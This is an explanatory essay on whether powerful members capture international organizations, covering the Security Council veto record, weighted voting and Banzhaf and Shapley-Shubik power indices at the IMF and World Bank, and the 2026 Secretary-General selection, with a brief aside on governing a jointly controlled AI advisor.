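# Capture of international organizations by their most powerful members: evidence from vetoes and weighted voting

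## What counts as capture, and how could anyone detect it?

States set up international organizations by treaty to do together what each would find hard to do alone, such as keeping the peace or lending to a country that has run out of foreign currency. Each organization has a stated purpose and is meant to serve all its members. But members differ enormously in wealth and armed strength, and in some organizations a few also have a veto, a larger share of the votes or control of the funding. An organization is captured when its decisions, lastingly or repeatedly, favour one member's interests over its stated purpose and rules. Researchers have looked for capture at the UN Security Council, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, whose rules openly favour some members, and at the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where every member has one vote.

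### Four bodies and their staffs

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and any one of them can veto a resolution that all the other members support. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and under the UN Charter a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately. The Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists, and it can then order sanctions or authorize force. All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, does the work that the Council and the other UN organs assign to it. The Secretary-General can also bring a threat to the Council's attention on their own initiative. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's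 recommendation.

The IMF lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, usually on condition that they change their economic policies, a practice called conditionality. It has 191 member countries (IMF 2024, factsheet on decision-making). Their finance ministers or central bank heads form a Board of Governors, which has delegated most of its powers to an Executive Board of 25 directors. The directors approve loans and discuss the staff's yearly review of each member's economy. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the sum it pays in, but the directors normally work by consensus and only sometimes take a formal vote. The Executive Board appoints a Managing Director for five years to chair the board and head the staff. The directors meet several times a week and, by the IMF's own description, rely largely on papers prepared by management and staff.

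The World Bank, which lends and gives grants for development, also has 25 executive directors. They decide on the loans that the Bank's President proposes and on the policies that guide its operations. In the Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the five largest shareholders each appoint a director, and the other members elect the rest every two years. The Bank's President chairs the board and votes only to break a tie. The World Bank describes directors as both officials of the Bank and representatives of the countries that chose them. The American director, whom the US President nominates and the Senate confirms, therefore has a duty as a Bank official to support its mission and a duty to represent the interests of the United States.

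The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and its staff run safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading member of any of the eight regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference of all members elects the remaining 22 for two years. A simple majority decides most questions, and no member has a veto. The board approves safeguards agreements, appoints the Director General with the General Conference's consent, and can formally decide that a state has broken its safeguards agreement (a non-compliance finding). Governments have disputed the allocation of seats since before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) follows the dispute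 from 1955 and reports that an amendment negotiated at some point between 1977 and 1999 has still not entered into force. The agency had 182 member states in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*, so about four in five have no seat at any given time.

Economists would call the members of an international organization principals and its staff their agent. The members delegate work to staff who know the files far better than they do. Delegation lets a permanent body keep working while governments disagree, but it also lets the staff pursue their own agenda, or that of a government with influence over them. The UN Charter and the IAEA Statute try to prevent this by forbidding staff to take outside instructions and committing members not to seek to influence them, but both rules are hard to police.

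### Agreed power, good evidence and capture

In *Informal governance in international organizations*, Randall Stone (2013) distinguished three kinds of power. Formal power is influence written into the rules, such as a veto, a larger vote share or a seat on a committee. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organization or shaping the agenda. Structural power comes from a member having attractive alternatives outside the organization, which makes other members fear that it will leave. Here, "informal influence" covers the last two, since both work outside the rules, through money, staffing, private pressure or the threat to leave.

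Stone's theory also explains why weaker members accept temporary control by a powerful state. A state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly hurt it, and everyone knows this. The weaker members therefore let it take control when it has strong interests at stake, and in return they get more say in ordinary times than their resources would earn them. The consequences of meddling, mostly bad publicity, have to be serious enough to keep it from becoming routine but not so serious that the strong state leaves. Stone thinks members rarely make this bargain explicitly.

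If that account is right, a single exception made in a crisis is part of the bargain, and the word capture should apply only when exceptions become the rule. Stone calls an organization "captured" when the passing concerns of the United States take it over, and he put the IMF in that class. He argued in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that the Fund had tilted so far toward American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The opposite danger is that an organization escapes capture but loses relevance. His example was the Security Council, which Washington pushed to the margins when the Council failed to back American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

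Power that members agreed to when they signed can be mistaken for capture. Amending the articles of the World Bank's main lending arm takes 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds just under 16 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, so it can block any amendment alone. Doing so may be selfish, but it follows the rules. The Security Council veto is a harder case, because the Charter also obliges the Council to act in accordance with the purposes of the United Nations and on behalf of all its members. A single veto does not prove capture. A long run of vetoes that shields the same ally from measures those purposes call for would follow the voting rule but defeat the reason for having a Council, and whether that counts as capture is open to argument.

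Stone wrote in *Controlling Institutions*, which covers the IMF, the World Trade Organization and the European Union, that informal practices exist mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect weak ones. This seems wrong, or at least half wrong, for the Security Council, where the UN Charter's voting article gives the most powerful members their largest privilege, the veto.

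A decision can also look like capture when a powerful member is right. Suppose the United States presses the IAEA board to find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and the board does so. If the inspectors' evidence shows a breach, the decision serves both an American interest and the agency's purpose, and a board without an American member should have reached it too. Pressure alone is therefore weak evidence of capture, and an outcome that pleases the powerful member is weaker still. The test is whether the same evidence would have led to the same result if the accused state were a friend of that member, or if a state with no leverage had brought the case.

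Informal influence does not always lead an organization away from its rules. In a collection introduced by Stone (2013), Morrison found that the World Bank's favouritism toward developing countries with seats on its Executive Board declined after institutional reforms, and argued that the United States and other leading donors had brought about those reforms informally. In the same collection, Kleine disputed that state power explains the informal habits of European Union lawmaking, and attributed them to governments' need to accommodate one another's domestic problems. A departure from written procedure is therefore a reason to investigate further, but is not enough to show capture.

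### How a strong member can act

The most visible channel is blocking. A permanent member casts a veto, or a large shareholder withholds the votes that a supermajority needs, and the record shows who did it. (Where the threat alone is enough, no draft may ever come to a vote, and the record shows nothing.)

A state that lacks enough votes can try to buy them. According to Vreeland and Dreher (2014), the United States, Japan and Germany give financial favours to elected members of the Security Council, through their own aid and through the IMF and the World Bank, and expect political support in return. If the pattern is real, these states use their influence over the two lenders to gain influence over the Council, which would suggest capture of the lenders as well as the Council.

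Powerful members can get softer terms for friendly countries without a vote. At several stages of an IMF programme, the staff have discretion over how much the country may borrow, which conditions it must accept, and whether the Fund suspends payments if the country misses them. Stone regards this kind of executive discretion as the easiest to influence. Judges are harder to influence because they must justify their rulings in legal terms. Bodies of member states fall somewhere between, since their debates are more open but somebody sets the agenda beforehand. Stone attributes American control at the IMF to the members' decision to build a weak Executive Board and a strong management, which left the United States an informal way to influence decisions.

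Choosing or removing staff works more slowly and may matter more. By custom, though not by rule, a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* explains that the formal requirement for the Bank's presidency is appointment by at least half the directors' votes, and that the custom has survived two decades of growing criticism. At the United Nations, the Security Council recommends the Secretary-General, which gives each permanent member a say in who is appointed or reappointed. A head who owes the job to one government may favor it without being told to. Staff who draft reports, forecasts and country reviews can likewise soften a sentence because a government called, or because they expected it to call.

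Funding is another source of control. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly excuses it. The penalty does not apply in the Security Council, so a permanent member that withholds its dues keeps its veto.

A powerful state can also gain influence from the prospect that it will leave. Stone argues that a state uses this structural power best when it never has to carry out the threat. Short of withdrawing, a leading power can move a negotiation from the G-7, a group of seven rich countries, to a smaller or larger group where it expects a better result. Weak members can leave too, at least in principle, and Stone treats this as the upper limit on how far the strong can go.

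### The missing comparison

Generous IMF lending to an ally of the United States is capture only if the Fund would have lent less to the same country in the same year had Washington been indifferent, and nobody can observe that. Comparing allies with non-allies doesn't solve the problem, because allies may be larger, more indebted or more likely to spread a crisis to their neighbours, and the Fund has legitimate reasons to care about all of that. Voting records help little, since many organizations decide by consensus or almost always vote unanimously.

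Rotating seats on the Security Council offer one way around the problem. An elected member becomes politically valuable when its term begins and loses much of that value two years later, on a date the Charter fixes. Its climate, colonial history and general poverty stay much the same throughout. If loans rise when the country takes its seat and fall when it leaves, economic need does not easily explain the pattern. The rise is harder to interpret, because countries campaign for seats, and a government that wins one may have changed in other ways that also attract lenders. The fall is better evidence because the ban on immediate re-election forces the member to leave.

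The usual tool for this comparison is a regression with country fixed effects. A regression estimates how much an outcome, say yearly loans, changes with some factor while holding other measured factors constant. Adding country fixed effects gives every country its own baseline, so that the estimate comes from comparing each country with itself at other times. In symbols:

loans(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + b × seat(i,t) + e(i,t)

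Here *i* is the country and *t* the year. a(i) is the country's baseline, g(t) covers whatever affected all countries that year, seat(i,t) equals 1 when the country is on the Council and 0 otherwise, and e(i,t) is everything left over. The main quantity to estimate is b, the average extra lending in a year with a seat.

An invented example shows why the baseline matters. Over ten years, a large country borrows 110 million dollars in each of the four years it serves on the Council and 100 million in each of the others. A small country borrows 26 million in each of its two Council years and 16 million otherwise. Pooling both countries' years gives average borrowing of 82 million with a seat and 52 million without, an apparent effect of 30 million. The true effect is 10 million a year for each country. The other 20 million appears only because the large borrower held a seat more often, and country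 fixed effects remove it. They cannot remove the effect of anything that changes at the same time as the seat, such as a new government that campaigns for the Council and turns to the IMF in the same year. A positive b also doesn't show who arranged the extra money or why.

Another design compares similar countries with different political ties. A researcher finds borrowers with comparable incomes, debts and reserves, some close to the United States and some not, and asks whether the close ones received larger loans or fewer conditions. But close ties to Washington may go along with things the data do not record, such as a finance ministry whose plans the Fund's economists find persuasive. In the 2011 book, Stone tightened the test by predicting where American influence should appear. He expected it in exceptions to the rules, for important countries only, and at moments when the borrower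 urgently needed the money. A hidden difference between the two groups could still produce a gap in average loan size, but only an unusual one would produce that whole pattern. He checked his predictions against the IMF's own records of which conditions borrowers met, which the Fund waived, and when it suspended a programme.

When there are too few decisions for statistical analysis, researchers have to study individual cases closely. They use archives and interviews with those present to reconstruct who knew what, who called whom, and when a draft changed. Stone did this for five financial crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001, alongside statistical analysis. A good case study can reveal a reversal that no change in the evidence explains, which a regression rarely can. But scholars tend to pick dramatic cases, participants have reputations to protect, and one proven intervention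 may not be part of a pattern. Because capture is by definition lasting or repeated, a case study alone usually cannot prove it, however good the documents are.

Writers on AI governance have begun to ask the same question about a shared superhuman advisor, a question-answering AI more capable than human experts that several states would control jointly. Some proposals for joint AI projects would base their voting rules on those of these organizations. All the methods described above depend on outside evidence that a researcher can check, such as a borrower's reserves, an inspector's samples or a country's loans before it took its seat. If no expert could second-guess the advisor, a member that had managed to bias its answers could present them as superior judgement, and it would be much harder to tell whether an answer was right or the result of influence. Leaving would also have different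 consequences, because a state that quits the IMF gives up its vote and its access to loans, whereas one that quit with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, could keep consulting the advisor alone if it had enough computers to run it.

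## How much power do vetoes and weighted votes give on paper?

Article 27 of the UN Charter, in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, sets the Security Council's voting rules. Each of the fifteen members has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and a member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful way to settle it. In practice, the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although a literal reading of "concurring votes" would. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with four permanent members abstaining and only one in favour, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure. A resolution therefore needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member against. Seven elected members can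 also block a resolution together, because the other eight cannot reach nine votes.

The IMF and the World Bank give more votes to members that contribute more money. Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up 5.502 percent of all votes. Each member also has one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, as the IMF explains in a note on its 2008 reform. Nearly all of Tuvalu's 1,477 votes are basic votes. On April 30, 2025, the United States had 831,394 votes, or 16.49 percent of the total, according to the annual report of the IMF (2025). Japan had 6.14 percent, China 6.08 and Germany 5.31. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives a figure of 17.43 percent for the United States, but this is its share of quotas, which is larger than its share of votes because of the basic votes.

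Loans and most policy decisions at the Fund need a simple majority. The nine largest members (the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, India and Russia) hold just over half the votes, so in principle they could outvote the other 182. A few decisions, including the interest rate the Fund charges borrowers, need 70 percent. The United States would need at least three other members, such as Japan, Germany and France, to block one of these. Changing quotas or amending the Fund's founding articles takes 85 percent, and the United States can block either alone. Japan, China and Germany could also do so together, with 17.5 percent of the votes.

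At the World Bank's main lending arm, members have one vote per share, plus basic votes that make up 5.55 percent of the total. The United States held 466,319 of 2,918,202 votes on April 16, 2026, or 15.98 percent, according to the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. Japan had 6.88 percent and China 5.75. Approving a project takes 50 percent of the votes, and amending the articles takes 85 percent. The United States can therefore block amendments alone, but its total is about 28,600 votes above the 15 percent needed to do so, slightly fewer than Indonesia holds. In the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, the United States had only 9.56 percent at the end of 2025, according to the World Bank's *Voting Power of Member Countries*. That is too little to block an 85 percent decision alone.

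### Counting decisive votes

These shares do not measure how often a member can change a result. For example, three members might have 50, 49 and 1 votes in a body where a proposal needs 51. The largest member can pass a proposal with the support of either of the others. The two smaller members have only 50 votes together, so they cannot pass anything without the largest. The member with 1 vote therefore has as much power as the member with 49, because either can help the largest member reach 51.

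A voting power index puts a number on this. The best known is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, although Lionel Penrose had devised the underlying measure in 1946. To calculate it, a researcher lists every coalition, meaning every combination of members, that can pass a proposal. In each coalition the researcher marks the members whose departure would make it fail. Each mark is called a swing, and a member's index is its own swings divided by everyone's swings:

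Banzhaf index of member i = swings of i ÷ swings of all members

In the example, the 50-vote member is decisive in all three winning coalitions. The 49-vote and 1-vote members are each decisive only as the 50-vote member's sole partner. That makes five swings, so the 50-vote member has 60 percent of the power and the other two have 20 percent each.

A member can also have votes but no power. In the Council of Ministers of the early European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed twelve votes to pass. Since every other country had an even number of votes, the others could never reach exactly eleven, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

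The Shapley-Shubik index, developed by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, assumes that members come out in support of a proposal one at a time. In each possible order, the decisive member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's power is the share of orders in which it is decisive. Three members can join in six orders. The 50-vote member is decisive in four of them and each of the others in one, so their shares of power are 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%.

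The same counting works for the Security Council. A winning coalition must contain all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. Of the 1,024 possible groups of elected members, including the empty group, 176 have three members or fewer, which leaves 848 winning coalitions. Each permanent member is decisive in all 848. An elected member is decisive only when it is one of exactly four elected members in favour. The other three can come from the remaining nine in 84 ways, so each elected member has 84 swings. The total is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080 swings, which gives each permanent member 16.7 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index and each elected member 1.7 percent.

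On the Shapley-Shubik index, an elected member gets the credit only if it is ninth in line, with all five permanent members and exactly three elected members ahead of it. There are 84 ways to choose those three, 8! orders for the eight members in front and 6! for the six behind, out of 15! orders in all (8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1):

84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! = 0.0019, or 0.19 percent

The permanent members share the rest, which gives them 19.6 percent each.

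A permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index and about 105 times on the Shapley-Shubik index. The ratios differ because the two indices weight large coalitions differently. In the Banzhaf calculation, the coalition of all fifteen members is one of 848 winning coalitions. In the Shapley-Shubik calculation, a permanent member is always decisive when it comes last in line, which happens in one order out of fifteen and supplies a third of its score.

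The economist Dennis Leech calculated both the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices for the IMF in *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund* (1998) but later preferred the Banzhaf index. *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech 2002) relies on an argument by the sociologist James Coleman. Coleman objected to treating power as a prize that the winning members share, as the Shapley-Shubik index does, because a public decision usually has the same consequences whoever cast the decisive vote. His argument seems right for the Security Council, since sanctions bind every UN member, whoever voted for them. The Banzhaf estimate that permanent members are ten times as powerful as elected ones should therefore carry more weight than the Shapley-Shubik estimate of a hundred times.

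The counts can also be used to measure the effect of a reform. Until August 1965 the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, according to the United Nations. Under that rule, the same method gives each permanent member 18.1 percent of the power and the six elected members 9.5 percent between them. Enlarging the Council to fifteen raised the elected members' joint share to 16.5 percent, but four more countries shared it, so each elected member's power hardly changed.

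All these figures are calculated as if members could vote only yes or no, so a permanent member's abstention counts as a veto. This makes resolutions look harder to pass than they are. On procedural questions, where no veto applies, all fifteen members have equal power.

### Blocking and acting at the IMF

The IMF's 191 members can combine in 2 to the power of 191 ways, too many to list by hand. Leech wrote an algorithm for such large bodies and applied it to the votes of 1999, when the Fund's Board of Governors had 178 members in his data. The United States then held 17.55 percent of the votes but had 25.4 percent of the power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, on ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. Every other member had slightly less power than its share of the votes. On the Executive Board, where the American director faces fewer and larger blocs, the United States had 22.3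 percent of the power.

The United States gains this bonus because the other votes are spread over so many countries. If those countries split more or less at random, their votes nearly cancel out, and the large American block decides the outcome. Leech found that the American vote would be decisive in 76 percent of the ways the other countries could vote. The figure for Japan, with 6.3 percent of the votes, was 17 percent.

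*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) repeated the calculation with the current votes. The United States has 16.49 percent of the votes and 23.26 percent of the power on ordinary decisions, so the intervening reforms have left the pattern in place. A country's power can also rise when its vote share falls. Petróczy cites work by Dreyer and Schotter on an earlier amendment that would have cut the vote share of 38 countries but raised their power on the Banzhaf index.

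At an 85 percent threshold, the American share of power falls to 2.91 percent, the same as Japan, China and Germany have. This looks absurd, since the United States alone has a veto. But the Banzhaf index gives each member's share of all the swings, and under so high a threshold almost every large member is decisive in almost every winning coalition. To separate the effects, Leech used three measures that Coleman had proposed. The power of a body to act is the proportion of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal. A member's power to block is the proportion of winning coalitions that would fail if it left, and its power to initiate is the proportion of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. Leech's results for the Board of Governors in 1999 were as follows:

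| Votes needed | Coalitions that can pass a proposal | US power to block | US power to initiate | Japan's power to block | Japan's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% | 12% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79% | 2.6% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

As the threshold rises, every member gains power to block decisions and loses power to pass them. If members voted by tossing coins, a proposal that needed 85 percent of the votes would pass about once in 80,000 votes. By the same measures, 2.6 percent of the possible coalitions can pass a Security Council resolution. A permanent member has complete power to block but only 2.7 percent power to initiate, while an elected member has 9.9 percent power to block and 0.3 percent power to initiate.

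Leech concluded that the 85 percent rule harms the United States as well as the Fund, because it gives Washington a veto but takes away nearly all its power to get its own proposals adopted. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations that created the IMF, had made the same objection in 1943. The American plan called for a four-fifths majority on major questions, when the United States expected to have a third of the votes. Keynes warned that small groups of countries could use the same rule to stop changes that Washington wanted. The American negotiators insisted, and in 1969 the members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 percent so that the United States could pay in a smaller share and keep its veto. According to Leech, the United States would need almost 70 percent of the votes to have 17.55 percent of the power under an 85 percent rule.

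Whether the veto is a disadvantage overall depends on what a member wants, since a country that is content with the existing rules loses little when they become nearly impossible to change. The United States also has both kinds of power, because the 85 percent rule covers only quotas, amendments and a few other major questions. Ordinary loans need only a simple majority, so the United States keeps its bonus there, and it can veto changes to the rules that produce the bonus.

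The United States can block an increase in IMF quotas without voting against it, simply by withholding consent. In December 2023 the Board of Governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota, to take effect only when members holding 85 percent of quotas had consented in writing. By October 29, 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent had consented, not including the United States, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Because the United States holds 17.43 percent of quotas, the other members cannot reach 85 percent without it. They can extend the deadline, which takes only a majority of the votes cast, but they cannot bring the increase into force. In April 2026 the Fund's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped the US Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing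 quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026).

Decisions that need 85 percent of the votes do eventually pass, which would be almost impossible under the coin-tossing model. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that the Fund's 2010 reforms needed acceptance from three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The main amendment took effect in January 2016. Governments negotiate until a proposal has enough support, and an index that counts every coalition equally does not account for this.

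Petróczy also found that power would best match votes at a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, depending on the measure of mismatch. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power, but only 26 percent of possible coalitions could pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority.

### What the indices leave out

The strongest critics of power indices have been the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, who attacked the use of these indices in studies of the European Union. They argued, according to Leech, that an index cannot explain how governments decide if it ignores what they want. In the three-member example, if the members with 50 and 49 votes always agree, the member with 1 vote never changes a result, yet its index stays at 20 percent. If the members with 50 and 1 votes always agree instead, they decide everything, and the member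 with 49 has no influence.

Leech replied that Garrett and Tsebelis had attacked a straw man. He argued that the indices are tools for designing institutions, and that a constitution has to work for governments whose future preferences nobody knows. This is a fair defense, but it limits what the indices can show about capture. Capture concerns what members actually do over many years, and an index calculated without their preferences can't show that. The indices are still useful for working out how much of a member's influence the voting rules could account for.

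Petróczy reviews work by Aleskerov and colleagues, who adjusted the calculation for the IMF's Executive Board to account for preferences, using region and political and economic ties to judge which countries were likely to side together. At an 85 percent threshold, they found that the group of countries then led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States. This result is hard to take at face value, because the United States can stop such a decision alone and the Dutch-led group cannot. The ordinary Banzhaf index has a similar weakness. At 85 percent, Japan's power to block looks almost as great as America's, but only because a randomly chosen winning coalition usually has very few votes to spare. Japan could not stop a proposal that every other member backed.

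Alliances also change the results. In the three-member example, the members with 49 votes and 1 vote have 40 percent of the power between them. If they agree always to vote together, nothing can pass unless both they and the largest member consent, so power divides 50/50. The ten elected members of the Security Council would gain even more from voting as a bloc. Each alone could defeat about a tenth of the winning coalitions by leaving, but together they could stop every resolution, just as a permanent member can. At the IMF, Petróczy reports, Dennis and Robert Leech found that a single vote for the whole European Union would reduce the disproportionate power of the United States.

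On the Fund's Executive Board, most countries belong to voting groups, and some lose their influence as a result. A director must cast the votes of every country in the group as a unit. Canada holds about two-thirds of the votes in a group with Ireland and ten Caribbean states (counting Belize), so if the group decided by weighted majority, none of the other eleven could ever change its position. The rules do not require groups to decide that way, and Leech noted that the Scandinavian group chose its director by rotation. With that reservation, Leech and Leech (2012), in *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, concluded that the system in effect disenfranchises many countries and gives Belgium and the Netherlands too much power. They compared 2006 with 2012 and found that the reforms in between had made little difference.

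The indices also measure only power over the vote on a proposal, not the power to draft it, choose its timing or keep a rival proposal off the agenda. The standard versions don't cover choices among more than two options, such as the appointment of an IMF Managing Director from a shortlist. Mayer and Napel, whose work Petróczy also reviews, simulated a choice among three candidates under different rules. The United States did best when the candidate with the most votes simply won, while the other directors did better with a runoff or a series of head-to-head votes. So whoever picks the voting procedure can shift the result without changing anyone's votes.

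The most serious omission from these calculations is the habit of deciding by consensus, which Leech attributes at the IMF to a wish to avoid confrontation. He argued that voting strength still matters because directors know how a vote would go and bargain accordingly, much as a company's managers listen to a large shareholder who seldom votes against them. This argument is plausible, but the calculations assume it and cannot test it. If directors bargain this way, the American advantage on loans is real but limited. A loan needs half the votes and the United States has about a sixth, so it cannot push one through for a friend with its own votes alone. It needs other governments to agree, or staff to write the proposal to suit it.

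## What has the Security Council veto stopped?

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft about foreign troops in Lebanon and Syria, according to Security Council Report's *The Veto*. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes by the five permanent members up to 7 April 2026. Two or three members sometimes veto the same text, so these vetoes blocked 265 proposals.

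| Permanent member | Before 1990 | 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total | Of these, on applications for UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

At least three more vetoes followed that year. In September, Russia and China each vetoed a US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026). In October, Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara, bringing the total to at least 323.

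In the UN's early years, the Soviet Union used many of its vetoes to keep out new members. The list of vetoes in *Security Council*, kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, includes Soviet vetoes against Italy, Libya, Japan and Kuwait. All four joined within a few years, so those vetoes only delayed their membership.

From 1970 the United States became the main user of the veto. It cast its first that March, alongside Britain, over Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), which a white minority then ruled. By the end of 1989 it had cast 67, while the Soviet Union cast ten in the same two decades. Twenty of the American vetoes and 24 of Britain's 30 concerned southern Africa. A vetoed measure could still pass later in a weaker form. On 31 October 1977 Britain, France and the United States vetoed three drafts on South Africa, and four days later the Council unanimously imposed a narrower arms embargo.

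Since 1990 most vetoes have concerned a few conflicts. The library lists 26 American vetoes in that period, one fewer than the table above. Of these, 22 fall under agenda items on the Palestinian question or the occupied Arab territories, including six from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. China and Russia vetoed two other drafts under these items. Between October 2011 and July 2023 Russia vetoed 19 drafts under other Middle East headings, nearly all on the war in Syria, and China joined it on ten. On Ukraine the library lists four Russian vetoes, including one on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began.

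A run of 22 vetoes on behalf of one ally looks much like capture. Governments that cast vetoes usually reply that the drafts were one-sided. China's ambassador complained in April 2026 that a draft on the Strait of Hormuz did not give a comprehensive and balanced picture of the conflict, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council fails to adopt draft resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and Washington has often made similar objections to drafts on Gaza. The complaint may be fair about a particular text, but it is a weak explanation of the whole record, because each government so regularly objects to imbalance in texts that would hurt its friends.

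### Blocks that the count misses

A permanent member can often get its way before any vote, because sponsors who expect a veto withdraw or weaken their draft. These cases are very hard to count, though some negotiations leave evidence. A researcher would have to know what text the sponsors would have proposed in a Council without vetoes, and how many votes it would have won.

The Hormuz draft is one example of a text weakened before a vote. Bahrain's first version would have let states use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for force, to keep the strait open, according to Global Times' *China-Russia veto helps curb Hormuz crisis, ceasefire key to solution* (2026). The version put to a vote on 7 April only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships. The obvious reason for the change was to avoid a veto, though the sponsors may also have needed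 the votes of elected members. China and Russia vetoed the weaker text anyway. If they had let it pass, the voting record would have shown an adopted resolution and no sign of the stronger draft.

Objections from Russia and China, which both hold vetoes, seem to have weakened the sanctions on Yemen in November 2026. The main account is *BM Güvenlik Konseyi’nden Yemen Kararı*, a report by the Iranian-linked news agency ABNA, so it needs some caution. Britain's first draft would have immediately restricted certain goods with both civilian and military uses, which the Houthi movement needs for its drones and missiles. After Russia and China objected, the final text put off the decision on the list of restricted goods until January 2027 and left out a description of the Houthis as terrorists. The Council passed it unanimously.

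A veto can also end work that the Council has already approved, because peacekeeping mandates expire and each renewal needs a new vote. The UN mission in Western Sahara had monitored a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement, since 1991. The United States proposed a draft that backed Morocco's plan for autonomy. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) describes the draft as a one-year extension of the mission under a new name, but the Associated Press reported that it would have closed the peacekeeping mission in April 2027 and replaced it with a political one (*Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, Boston 25 News).

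Russia vetoed the American draft on 30 October and then proposed a plain one-year extension. Only three members voted for it, one voted against and 11 abstained, so it failed without the United States having to use its veto. The official count will show one Russian veto, but the mission also ended because most of the Council would not support the simple renewal. Nobody can tell how many of the 11 abstained because they expected an American veto. Lists of vetoes also omit missions that were never proposed, and Gaston argues that divisions among the permanent members have made the Council less likely to create missions.

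### The veto over the Secretary-General

The total of 320 excludes two vetoes on the appointment of a Secretary-General, because the Council voted in private and no official record names the members that cast them. The library attributes the 1953 veto to the Soviet Union and the one on 19 November 1996 to the United States. Both governments later acknowledged their vetoes unofficially.

In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat whom the other 14 members supported. Within a month the Council had recommended Kofi Annan instead. A permanent member can therefore use a single vote to deny the head of the secretariat another term. This also gives it a form of control over later Secretaries-General, since any who hope for a second term have reason to avoid the same fate. The threat may affect their daily choices, but that is hard to prove.

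The same power also operates at an earlier stage in the choice of a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. Candidates publish a vision statement, disclose their campaign funding and take part in webcast dialogues with the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The Council then holds secret polls in which members encourage or discourage each candidate, and the five permanent members use red ballots. The results leak, but permanent members don't have to explain their opposition, as reporters complained in allAfrica's *Liberia Seeks Breakthrough On Next UN Secretary General*.

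By 4 December, ten polls had produced no winner, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the tenth, with 11 members encouraging her and four discouraging her. That was enough for a recommendation, which needs nine votes, but two of the four were permanent members, who can veto it. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and five against, but only one permanent member opposed her, down from three in November. Three permanent members discouraged Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA. His inspectors monitor Iran's nuclear programme, and the governments whose support he sought disagree sharply about Iran.

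A permanent member that discourages a candidate in a poll has not cast a formal veto and can change its mind. The Council has also chosen late before, recommending Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, less than two weeks before he took office. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) notes that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree. The American ambassador has raised the possibility of a caretaker Secretary-General.

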